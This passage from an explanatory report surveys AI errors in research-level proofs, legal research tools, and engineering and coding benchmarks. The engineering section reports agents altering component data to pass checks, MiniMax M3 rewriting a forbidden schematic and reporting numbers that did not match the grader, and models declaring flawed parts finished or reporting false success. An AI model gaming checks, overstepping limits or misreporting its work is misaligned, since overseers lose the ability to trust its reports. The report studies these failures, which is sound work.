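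Other solutions were correct but borrowed their arguments without credit. Richard Schwartz set Problem 2, a variant of a question about paper Möbius bands that he had recently answered in print. Three systems solved it by adapting his proof. ProofCouncil followed parts of his paper line by line, even reusing the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited it. The UCLA harness cited two much older authors on the subject but not Schwartz.

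Abouzaid and colleagues write that such a submission from a person would have been flagged for plagiarism. All three solutions still passed because the rules did not allow referees to grade a correct and comprehensible proof below "minor revisions" for bad citations. Missing references also make errors harder to find. In its solution to Problem 9, ProofCouncil called some results from recent papers "standard", and the referees found that this made the proof harder to check.

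By October the systems cited the literature better, but referees still judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition.

### A proof that confuses "almost every" with "every"

ChatGPT's solution to Problem 5 claimed to be complete, and its error was small and hard to find. The problem concerns the equation

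∂u/∂t = ½ ∂²u/∂x² + δ₀(u) + noise

One can picture u as the height of a string pinned at both ends. Random noise shakes the string, the first term on the right smooths it, and the second gives it a sharp push wherever its height is zero. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over the string's possible shapes that does not change over time. The question was whether there can be more than one invariant measure.

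ChatGPT began by showing that there is at least one, using a known distribution called a Gibbs measure. This part was correct, although ChatGPT did not credit the earlier work.

To rule out a second, ChatGPT relied on absolute continuity, which here means that any set of shapes with probability zero under the Gibbs measure also has probability zero under the distribution of shapes that the string takes over time from its starting shape. ChatGPT called this the "key point" and needed it to hold for every starting shape. But the published result it cited establishes the property only for almost every starting shape, which allows exceptions with total probability zero.

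A simpler, invented process shows why the exceptions matter. Suppose a point moves on the line segment from 0 to 1. From any position except 0, it jumps to a uniformly random position, but once at 0 it stays there. The uniform distribution is invariant, and absolute continuity holds for every starting position except 0, which has probability zero under that distribution. Yet the process has a second invariant distribution, in which the point is always at 0. If absolute continuity held at 0, the point could not stay there, and this second distribution would not be invariant.

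A theorem about almost every starting shape does not rule out a second invariant measure among the exceptions. ChatGPT's answer cost $11, and all three referees recommended rejection. According to the report on the solution, a non-expert would find the error hard to isolate.

ProofCouncil spent $313 on the same problem and proved the missing part. It first bounded the effect of the sharp push, then used that bound to prove absolute continuity for the process itself. The referees rated this solution essentially flawless, and one of its intermediate results was somewhat stronger than its counterpart in the human proof.

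### How the errors fit the seven kinds

ChatGPT's mistake on Problem 5 was a misrepresentation, because it claimed that a real theorem proves more than it does. Other failures in the second batch match most of the remaining kinds of error in the first section's table.

| Kind of error | Example from the second batch |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Momus invented a definition of the central concept in Problem 10 and cited a paper that predates the general definition |
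| Misrepresentation | ProofCouncil cited two works for a crucial "fact" in Problem 8; one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant |
| Unsupported step | Momus solved an easy case of Problem 6, then used an unjustified claim to announce a full solution |
| Altered problem | The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one in Problem 4 |
| Propagated error | The UCLA harness based its main argument for Problem 3 on a false lemma |

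Specification mismatches and destructive actions do not appear, because the test used neither formal checks nor live systems. Uncredited borrowing does not fit any of the seven kinds, since the mathematics itself may be sound.

One failure falls between fabrication and misrepresentation. Problem 4 came from Larry Guth, a mathematician at MIT. ChatGPT stated a "Quoted Theorem" that was essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's papers. The paper exists, but it contains no such statement. ChatGPT then derived the required result from the invented theorem in a few trivial steps. This error resembles attributing invented words to a real opinion in a legal brief, and both can be caught by reading the cited source.

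Referees could find some errors without consulting any source. In Problem 4, which concerns maps between four-dimensional boxes, Momus stated two inequalities on its first page. Scaling both boxes by a factor c multiplies the left-hand sides of the inequalities by c⁴ and the right-hand sides by c⁵, so neither inequality can hold at every size.

The second batch also shows that a small sample reveals little about the range of errors. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee did not confirm any fabricated citations in their eight Gemini proofs, but ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a much stronger model, invented the theorem for Problem 4. Unsupported steps were common in both sets of proofs.

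Jiang and colleagues built a tool that translates problems into formal language and checks for four kinds of alteration: changed domains, added hypotheses, omitted cases and weakened conclusions. The UCLA harness's theorem for Problem 4 had a weakened conclusion. A missing absolute value sign, like the one in the *AdvancedMathBench* example, leads to an omitted case.

### Declining to answer

In the second batch, ProofCouncil also failed on Problem 4, at a cost of $951, but it made some real progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. The editors gave its solution the same grade, a rejection, as ChatGPT's proof, which relied on an invented theorem. A mathematician would be much better off with ProofCouncil's answer, because ChatGPT's could lead them to rely on a false proof.

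The prompt that OpenAI supplied gave ChatGPT little encouragement to admit failure, instructing it to "work very hard" and "not return until a complete proof is achieved".

In October, First Proof introduced negative scores to give systems a reason to give no answer instead of a wrong one. If, for example, a correct proof scores 1, a wrong proof −1 and a declined problem 0, a system should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. This is the penalty rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 0.5.

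The table shows the October results scored under this simplified rule, with every submitted answer treated as either right or wrong. The last column uses a threshold of 0.9, at which each wrong answer loses 9 points. The referees' actual scores were averages on a continuous scale, so these totals are only illustrations.

| System | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Total with penalty of 1 | Total with penalty of 9 |
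|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | −20 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | −15 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −50 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −90 |

MerLean solved more problems than Siege, but Siege scores higher under both penalties because it gave fewer wrong answers. Under the heavier penalty, Siege also overtakes GPT-6 Astra. Every system except ProofCouncil has a negative total in the last column, so a mathematician who would lose days to a false lemma should be wary of using those systems' proofs unchecked.

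Siege also made mistakes in judging when to answer. Other systems solved all five problems that it declined, and two of the five answers it submitted were not correct. This gave it a success rate of 60% on the problems it answered, compared with Astra's 70% on all ten. Five answers are too few to compare the underlying models, but they show that a system can decline half the problems and still be unreliable on the rest.

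### When the statement is false

Research mathematicians often don't know whether a conjecture is true, so an AI system also has to notice when it is false. Problem 7 in the second batch tested this. The task was to determine whether a certain space built from cells is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point. It is not, but the mathematicians who posed the problem had spent two or three hours trying to prove a step towards showing that it is before they looked for a counterexample. All four AI systems found a counterexample.

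Momus made the opposite mistake on Problems 1 and 8, where it tried to prove that the answer was no when the correct answer is yes. On Problem 1 it also added an unnecessary hypothesis and spent most of its proof verifying it. Because the Momus run had technical faults, these errors are weak evidence about Gemini 3.1 Pro.

All three of these problems asked a neutral question. Others in the second batch told the system to prove a stated result, and those results were all true. The batch therefore doesn't measure how often a system will "prove" a false statement that a user presents as a theorem. ChatGPT's answer to Problem 4 suggests that this could happen, because a system that invents a published theorem to match the requested result can do so even if the result is false.

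A system can also make a false claim of its own. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of AI agents that search for proofs together, includes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed that the answer to a problem was 3/5 and that a known bound of 2/3 could be improved. Both claims were wrong, and an AI verifier found fatal flaws in the argument for the new bound.

### Different proofs and different graders

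A proof can differ from the published one and still be correct. In the second batch, AI systems found new arguments for Problems 3, 5 and 9, so a grader who only compared them with the human solutions might have marked correct arguments as wrong.

*AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), a study of AI proofs of propositions from Euclid, separates differences from errors. The model had to list every earlier result, postulate or definition-like principle that its proof used. The study compared each list with the citations in Thomas Heath's edition of Euclid, using the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of citations the two lists share by the number that appear in either. If Heath cites four results and the model cites five, with three in common, the two lists contain six different results and the coefficient is 3/6 = 0.5.

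A low coefficient does not mean that a proof is wrong, so an AI judge sorted the proofs into four groups: those with exactly the same citations as Heath's, those that followed the same path in finer or coarser detail, those that took a different valid route, and those with an identifiable logical defect. Only proofs in the last group count as errors. Because the judge is itself an AI system, it could miss a defect or mistake an unusual route for one.

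The choice of grader can change the results considerably. Jiang and colleagues ran their own harness, Ansatz, on the second batch and recorded a pass on all ten problems. An AI verifier had accepted full solutions to nine of them, and the tenth pass was for a partial answer to Problem 3. When human experts graded the batch in June, no system passed on more than six problems. Ansatz may well be better than the earlier systems, but Jiang and colleagues distinguish their model-assessed results from expert validation. Anyone who uses these problems now also has to make sure that the system can't find the human solutions, which First Proof published in June.

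### Limits of the tests

Software faults can look like mathematical failures. ProofCouncil gave no answer to Problem 6, a lattice theory problem, because of server errors. In the run that *Viva La Vida* describes, two AI verifiers rejected the false proof for mathematical reasons, and a third crashed. The harness recorded the crash as a third rejection, so the stored result looked unanimous.

The selection of problems also affects the pass rates. Before the second batch, the organisers tested every candidate problem on several public models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5 below the Pro model. None of those models solved any of the final ten problems. This screening favours problems that are hard for current AI systems, so the results probably understate how well the systems would do on ordinary lemmas. But a mathematician had already solved or partly solved each problem within a few pages,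 and there is no such assurance for an open conjecture. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead tests models on randomly sampled conjectures from recent papers, which should better represent the problems mathematicians leave open.

Tests on known proofs of at most 12 pages also reveal little about much longer arguments. If errors accumulate, a system that usually succeeds on 10-page proofs may still fail on 100-page ones. The tests start from fully stated questions, so they don't cover errors in choosing a definition or deciding what is worth proving.

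Each system in the second and third batches had only one attempt at each problem. ProofCouncil answered nine problems correctly in October, but it might fail some of them on a second run. To measure ProofCouncil's reliability, First Proof would need to run the same version several times on the same ten problems and have experts grade every proof.

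## Controlled tests of legal research

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) tested four general-purpose models, GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, none of which could search a legal database. Some questions could be answered from public records, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. Others required reading the opinion, such as what rule the case established, known as its holding.

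The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each level of the US federal courts and asked language models 14 kinds of question about them. For nine kinds, a program could check the answers against existing records. A wrong answer counted as a hallucination, the usual term for false output from a language model, but a refusal did not. GPT-4 was wrong on 58% of the questions of these nine kinds and Llama 2 on 88%.

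No database records the facts or holding of a case in a form that a program can easily compare with a model's answer, so Dahl and colleagues asked each model these questions twice, with some randomness in its output, and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions. If the landlord wins in one answer and the tenant wins in the other, at least one answer is false. Two matching answers can both be wrong, so this method gives only a minimum error rate, which was 63% for questions about a case's central holding.

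The models erred least often on Supreme Court cases and most often on district court cases. Among Supreme Court cases, they erred much less often on the most prominent tenth. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues that models do worst on facts that appear rarely in their training data. The pattern is a problem for most litigants, who need the law of their local court.

The models did best when asked whether a case existed, partly because they tended to answer "yes" about any case. Asking one to confirm a citation therefore gave little protection against a false one. They also often accepted false premises, for example by giving the year a case was overruled when no court had overruled it. Llama 2 appeared better at rejecting false premises, but often because it denied that a real case or judge existed.

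### Why retrieval does not prevent misstatements

Commercial research tools add retrieval, which means they search a legal database for documents relevant to the question and put text from them into the model's prompt. The model uses that text to write its answer. LexisNexis, one of the two dominant American legal publishers, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations".

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested three of these tools on 202 questions between March and May 2024. The researchers registered the questions in advance, so they could not select ones that the tools got wrong. The set included bar exam questions, disagreements between courts, overruled cases and false premises. The researchers graded the answers by hand and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that did not support its claims. They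 counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | About 45% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated equally often, but Ask Practical Law AI left far more questions without a complete answer. Its complete answers were wrong about twice as often as Lexis+ AI's.

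GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more than any of the three tools on the same 202 questions. This is better evidence that retrieval helps than the fall from 58% to 17%, which comes from two studies with different questions and definitions. Answer length also affects the rates, because a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as hallucinated. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219.

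A tool that finds a real case can still misstate it. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Supreme Court held. In a case about the virtual world Second Life, it attributed the defendant's promise to the court. Lexis+ AI described a rule on car searches as good law and cited the decision that overruled it. A judicial opinion sets out the parties' arguments, the lower court's reasoning and often rules that the court goes on to reject, so an accurately quoted sentence can contradict the opinion's holding.

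The search itself can also fail. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI described a real case with a plaintiff named William Luther. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's. A better search engine would therefore probably have helped Lexis+ AI more.

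These products have since changed, and LexisNexis released a second version soon after the test. But retrieval has continued to cause problems in other tools. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a trial in which experienced defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, which had access to a small set of relevant briefs, and found problems in 66% of the answers. The problems included incomplete answers and missed legal context as well as false statements, so the figure is not comparable with the 17% to 33% above.

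### When the right authority is missing

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether model versions available in October 2026 recognise when no case supports the point a lawyer wants to make. The test uses 5,314 multiple-choice questions from CaseHOLD, a larger set made from American judicial opinions. Judges often follow a citation with a short bracketed summary of the cited case's holding. CaseHOLD removes the summary and offers five candidates: the real one and four similarly worded holdings from other cases.

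Demir added a sixth option, "none". In 1,670 of the questions, he also replaced the real holding with a wrong one, making "none" the correct answer. The answer key comes from the original opinions, so the test needs no human grader.

Six ordinary language models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of these 1,670 questions. Demir also tested four decision models, which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. These chose wrongly in 30% to 61% of the questions. The table shows some of these results.

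| Model | Type | Overall accuracy | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when the right holding was there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 78.4% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 62.1% | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 56.5% | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 73.6% | 41.0% | 9.5% |
| pplx-decider | Decision model | 73.1% | 56.5% | 1.8% |
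| Jev | Decision model | 63.9% | 30.1% | 26.2% |

A model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how often it will choose a holding when none is right. d1-ultra and pplx-decider are almost equally accurate, but pplx-decider made this error much more often. Jev made it least often of all, but rejected the right holding about a quarter of the time.

Which model is best depends on the relative cost of the two mistakes. A wrong citation can reach a court, while an unnecessary "none" costs a lawyer another search. Demir scores this as

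cost = k × wrong citations + unnecessary reviews

where k is how many times worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review by a person. On the 3,720 questions used for this comparison, Gemini alone gave wrong citations on 18.4% and caused unnecessary reviews on 3.0%. Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed, and sent the other questions to a person. Wrong citations fell to 9.4%, and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7%. With k = 1, the cost is 21.4 for Gemini alone and 22.1 for the pair. With k = 5, it is 95.0 for Gemini alone and 59.7 for the pair. The second model is worth using once a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times as bad as an unnecessary review, and few lawyers would put the figure that low.

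Most of the models tested were cheap. The language models ran at their lowest reasoning settings, had no retrieval, and received only the passage that cited the case, not the cited opinion, so a wrong holding might look plausible even to a careful reader. The test shows that current models can still choose a wrong authority over none, but because of these limits the results are not error rates for the best research products of late 2026. Demir also cites a finding by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson that the rate of false citations did not fall consistently across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

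### Comparing AI with lawyers, and lawyers with AI

Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025) reports that AI tools scored 74% to 78% overall, while lawyers averaged 69%. On accuracy alone, the AI tools averaged 80% and the lawyers 71%. Specialist legal tools scored only slightly higher than ChatGPT in most areas, though they did better on the authority of their sources, at 76% against 70%. The lawyers scored higher than the AI tools on four of the ten question types. These averages do not measure how serious each mistake was, so a tool with a higher score could still make more of the mistakes that lose a case.

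Lawyers who use AI can correct its errors. A researcher who worked on a 2024 trial argues in *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (Insurance Thought Leadership) that the useful comparison is between lawyers with AI and similar lawyers without it. Randomised trials make this comparison, though mostly with students.

In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave about 60 law students four drafting tasks, including a contract and a client memo. They assigned GPT-4 at random and graded the work without knowing who had used it. According to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, the students worked 12% to 32% faster with GPT-4, depending on the task. The quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently.

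*AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025) tested two newer kinds of system, a legal tool with retrieval (Vincent AI) and an early OpenAI model that reasons before answering (o1-preview). In the study, 127 students at the universities of Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks, two with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI (Law Quadrangle, 2025). Both systems improved the quality of the work significantly. AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports productivity gains of 38% to 140% across five of the tasks.

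AI World reports that work done with Vincent AI contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI, whereas o1-preview introduced new ones but also deepened the analysis. The result for Vincent AI is compatible with the high error rates that Magesh and colleagues found in other retrieval tools, because the trial graded finished work. The students may have corrected the tool's mistakes, or the tasks may have led it to make fewer. The trial ran in October and early November 2024, so it provides little evidence about the invented authorities that current reasoning models produce.

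*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a more recent trial on a narrower task, reviewing default judgments in debt cases. A default judgment is a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers with a purpose-built AI assistant were faster and more accurate. The assistant highlights and cites passages in the documents, which may have helped. The paper also describes an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students, in which highlighting cut the time to read legal complaints by 30% with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting directs readers to the original text, which may also make errors easier to catch.

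### Does the authority support the claim?

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose grading each important claim in a legal answer by its "legal warrant", meaning whether the cited authority supports the claim in the user's situation. To apply this test to the appeal against the Department of Veterans Affairs from the first section, suppose the court entered judgment on 1 May 2026 and an AI system tells the losing party, "You have 30 days under Rule 4(a)(1)(A)."

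| Condition | Applied to the appeal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Rule 4(a)(1)(A) is a real rule | Pass |
| Jurisdiction | The case is in federal court, so federal rules apply, not a state's | Pass |
| Date | The rule was in force in May 2026 | Pass |
| Court | The appeal goes from a district court to a court of appeals; bankruptcy appeals have their own rule | Pass |
| Procedural posture | There is a final judgment and no motion pending; a timely motion for a new trial would usually delay the start of the period | Pass |
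| Legal status | The rule is binding, unlike an agency's web page about appeals | Pass |
| Support on these facts | A federal agency is a party, so the 60-day period in Rule 4(a)(1)(B) applies and ends on 30 June | Fail |

Changing one fact can alter any of these results. For instance, if the judgment came from a state court, the same sentence would also fail on jurisdiction.

A system could avoid every false claim by telling all users to consult a lawyer, so Taranukhin and Shwartz also grade whether the system was right to answer, ask for a missing fact, give a warning, correct a false premise or decline. In the appeal example, a refusal fails because the system could have given the 60-day rule. If a tenant asks how long they have to sue over broken heating, the system should ask where they live before giving a deadline.

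Taranukhin and Shwartz tried out the scheme by writing 18 answers to six questions themselves and grading 42 pairs of claims and authorities. The trial shows that the labels can distinguish citations that are merely real from those that are also sound, but it does not measure how often a deployed system would fail.

There is a good case for checking only whether each citation exists. A database search takes little time, and different graders will usually reach the same result. By contrast, Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a set of 250 questions would need 125 to 250 hours of expert work. Experts also disagree. When a fourth grader relabelled 48 of the answers in the study by Magesh and colleagues, the new label matched the original 85.4% of the time. An invented case is also useless, whereas an overruled one may lead a researcher to the decision that replaced it. UNC Law Library's *Handling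 Hallucinations* (2026) notes that legal hallucinations still have no settled classification, although courts readily recognise a fake case or quotation.

A tool can pass a check that its citations exist and still be useless. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool could pass by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in reply to every question. The check also becomes worse at telling good tools from bad ones as retrieval makes invented cases rarer. A sensible test would check that every citation exists and reserve expert grading for claims that could do serious harm if wrong, such as deadlines. Taranukhin and Shwartz likewise give more weight to errors that could make the user lose a right.

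### The lawyer's own checking

Tests of legal research tools measure errors in the tools' answers before a lawyer has reviewed them. Suppose one tool gives 17 wrong answers in 100 and its user catches half of them, while another gives 33 and its user catches nine in ten. About eight or nine errors remain with the more accurate tool, compared with about three with the other. These catch rates are invented, but they show why a tool's error rate alone does not determine how many mistakes will reach a court.

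Magesh and colleagues argue that a lawyer must either verify every statement and citation, which uses up much of the time the tool saves, or accept a risk the vendor has not disclosed. Longer answers take longer to verify, and a hurried reader may trust an answer because it links to a real case.

The results of the randomised trials reflect whatever checking the participants chose to do. But the students had no client, no opposing lawyer and no judge who might punish them for a false citation. They may have checked less than a practising lawyer would, or more than a lawyer with several other cases due the same day. People without a lawyer differ from both groups because they may lack the training to spot a misread case.

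## Controlled tests of engineering and software work

Engineers can check many designs by calculation or simulation, so a program can grade AI designs without an expert reading each one. But the program applies only the checks someone gave it, and a correct calculation doesn't show that a design works if the inputs are wrong.

### Mechanical parts

In *Done Is Not Correct*, Rodrigues, Rodrigues and G (2026) gave four models written specifications for 13 mechanical parts, such as flanges, shafts and brackets. The models wrote code to build each part in a computer-aided design (CAD) program. A grader then measured properties of the solid, including its volume and the position and depth of its holes. Each model attempted each part three times, which gave 156 attempts for each way of working.

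At first the models wrote the code once and never saw the result. In 153 attempts they declared the part finished, but only 64% of those claims were true. In 33 of the false claims, the code produced no valid solid, which a user would notice immediately. In the other 22, which Rodrigues and colleagues call silent failures, the code produced a part that looked finished but failed at least one check.

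The models then worked in a harness that measured each version of the part and accepted a claim of completion only after the model had seen the measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell from 22 to 5, and 96% of claims were true. When the models got the same measurements but could declare the part finished before looking at them, there were 14 silent failures and 68% of claims were true. The difference between 5 and 14 silent failures could be chance (p = 0.056), but the drop from 96% to 68% in true claims is far too large to be chance.

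Most of the errors were large, and halving every tolerance did not change any verdict. One model drilled holes 5 mm deep in a plate 8 mm thick, though they should have gone through it. DeepSeek-V3.2 made a bushing with a bore 15 mm long instead of 30 mm. After receiving the measurement, it wrote that the bore was half the required length but still described the part as finished.

A third way of working, with separate planning, coding and checking roles, produced 4 silent failures, bringing the total to 31. Thirteen of these involved a single L-shaped bracket and were partly caused by its specification, which allowed a base depth of either 40 or 48 mm. A mechanical engineer who regraded the parts without seeing the verdicts passed 9 of the 13. With the bracket excluded, the harness that required measurements still reduced silent failures from 16 to 2.

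### Circuits

*Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) has 50 tasks, including the design of amplifiers, voltage references and data converters, from 17 chip designers. An agent has two hours and a free circuit simulator. A separate grader then simulates the submitted circuit under prescribed conditions and passes it only if it meets every limit. The number of checks ranges from 11 to 2,083, depending on the task.

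The benchmark tested 15 combinations of model, settings and harness, with three attempts at each task. Pass rates ranged from 8% to 78%, and Claude Fable 5 did best. Of the 1,388 failed attempts, the grader rejected only 24 for breaking the submission rules. The others failed in simulation, did the wrong thing or missed a performance limit. *SAFTAC* (2026), another study of circuit design, found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 4.7. Only 0.1% of the model's circuits had invalid syntax, but 37.8% missed the specification. Giving the model simulation results and a second attempt raised its success rate from 55.5% to 70.4%.

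Models that were good at coding were not always good at the circuit tasks. Six models scored between 67 and 70 on a software benchmark, but their pass rates on the circuit tasks ranged from 31% to 78%.

Agents can also interfere with the checks on their work. Reviewers of the analog benchmark found that agents had tried to alter temperature coefficients in the chip manufacturer's component data, so the team put that data and the tests out of the agents' reach. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), a smaller set of chip tasks, MiniMax M3 rewrote a schematic it was forbidden to change. On another task, the numbers it reported did not match the grader's measurements.

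### Buildings

*Vibe Building* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on structural design under six families of building codes, including those of China, Europe and the United States. The agents chose features such as column size and the number of walls. A physics engine calculated how the building would respond to gravity, wind and earthquakes, then compared the results with the code's limits.

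The researchers then ran the final designs through checks that the agents could not use while designing. These checks simulated the building's response to recorded earthquakes and to wind over time, and tested whether each beam's clear span was at least four times its depth. The table shows four of the 20 combinations of harness and model. PE-Loop is the researchers' own harness.

| Harness and model | Met code limits | Passed earthquake check | Passed wind check | Met beam rule | Passed everything |
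|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-Loop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 91.3% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 46.4% | 35.6% |
| Claude Code, GLM 5.2 Fast | 86.9% | 56.9% | 67.2% | 56.4% | 29.7% |
| PE-Loop, Kimi K3 | 83.1% | 61.5% | 71.0% | 43.3% | 28.2% |
| Codex, Kimi K3 | 30.5% | 26.7% | 27.4% | 24.6% | 21.3% |

No combination passed everything on more than 35.6% of the designs. An agent that repeatedly revises a design until it meets the limits can still miss a requirement that nobody included in the loop, such as the beam rule. PE-Loop has an optional step that enforces this rule, but the researchers left that step out of these runs to see how often the search alone would meet it. They tested no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, although they used those companies' harnesses, Codex and Claude Code.

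Jiang, Luo and colleagues also used a language model instead of the physics engine to judge the designs, and left everything else unchanged. Of the designs the language model accepted, 58.43% did not comply.

### A beam with the wrong supports

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes language models misreading structural problems by confusing the span with the total length or getting the direction of a load wrong. A wrong assumption about supports can do as much damage, as an invented example shows.

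A steel floor beam spans 6 m and carries 30 kN per metre. Its ends rest on walls and can rotate, but the brief does not mention this, and an AI system assumes that the walls hold the ends rigid. With load w per metre and span L, the largest bending moment and deflection are

rigid ends: wL²/12 and wL⁴/(384EI)

ends free to rotate: wL²/8 and 5wL⁴/(384EI)

E is the stiffness of steel, 210,000 N/mm². I depends on the shape of the cross-section and is 5,790 cm⁴ here. The stress is the moment divided by the section modulus, which is 429 cm³ for this beam.

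| | AI system's assumption | Real beam | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bending moment | 90 kN·m | 135 kN·m | — |
| Stress | 210 N/mm² | 315 N/mm² | 235 N/mm² |
| Deflection | 8.3 mm | 42 mm | 24 mm |

The deflection limit is the span divided by 250, which the framework uses for beams whose ends can rotate. For simplicity, the example uses one load for both checks and ignores buckling.

The calculated stress is 89% of the steel's strength, and the calculated deflection is about a third of the limit, so the design looks economical with a small margin. The actual stress is a third above the steel's strength. Simulation software would not reveal the mistake, because it would correctly analyse a beam with rigid ends. To find it, someone has to compare the supports in the model with those in the building.

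Design briefs often leave loads and supports open to interpretation. *Consequence-guided clarification* (2026) examined 134 cases in which the loads or supports had more than one possible reading and the design process used a default without flagging the ambiguity. In 101 cases, the design fell outside the study's performance tolerance under at least one possible reading. In 65, it did so under the reading the researchers had selected as the true one. The tolerance concerned performance, so these are not counts of unsafe structures.

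Agents can do useful design work when a person sets up the problem. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an agent redesigned a magnesium stent using at most fifteen simulations and reduced the strain measure it was minimising by a third. A person had to write the simulation set-up because weaker models accepted incorrect set-ups and reported success.

### How software tests mislead

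Most coding benchmarks grade an agent by running tests on its code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from open-source Python projects, each based on a reported issue that developers later resolved. The agent sees the report and the old code. The grader then runs two sets of hidden tests, and the agent's code must pass all of them. The first set fails on the old code and checks whether the agent has fixed the issue. The second set passes on the old code and checks whether the repair has broken anything else.

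OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair without that function failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not specify. For example, one description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

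OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the benchmark's 500. If the tests for those 82 rejected every correct repair that did not happen to match the hidden requirements, a model that understood every description perfectly would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

Scores can also be too high, because a model may have seen the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not specify. The model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter.

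OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review using AI agents found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI put the share at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. Unsolvable is a narrower category than broken, because some broken tasks are too easy to pass. The human engineers in OpenAI's audit most often chose "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete repairs through, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark.

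The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro had reached 80.3%. Even by the lower count of broken tasks, only 72.6% of the benchmark was sound, so the leading model must have passed broken tasks that made up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. It may have guessed unstated requirements, remembered the solutions or benefited from weak tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

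### Would maintainers accept the code?

For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR asked four maintainers from three projects, who decide which changes those projects accept, to review 296 AI-written patches. Nearly all the patches had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved 68% of the human patches. After adjusting for this, METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

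Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the fault or broke other code, but others worked and were rejected only for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, so that half is not an error rate. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their code after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so later agents may do better.

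The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found that the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one issue. This is consistent with OpenAI's audit, which looked only at problems that a model often failed.

### Proved code with a weak specification

Formal verification proves that code meets its specification for every permitted input, while tests check only a limited set. The specification may still leave out something that matters, as with lean-zip. The table extends the first section's example of a sorting program that returns an empty list. It shows what a faulty routine could do with the list [2, 1, 2] under progressively stricter specifications.

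| What the proof must establish about the output | Wrong output that still passes |
|---|---|
| It is in order | [ ] |
| It is in order and as long as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It is in order, as long as the input, and has the same set of values | [1, 1, 2] |
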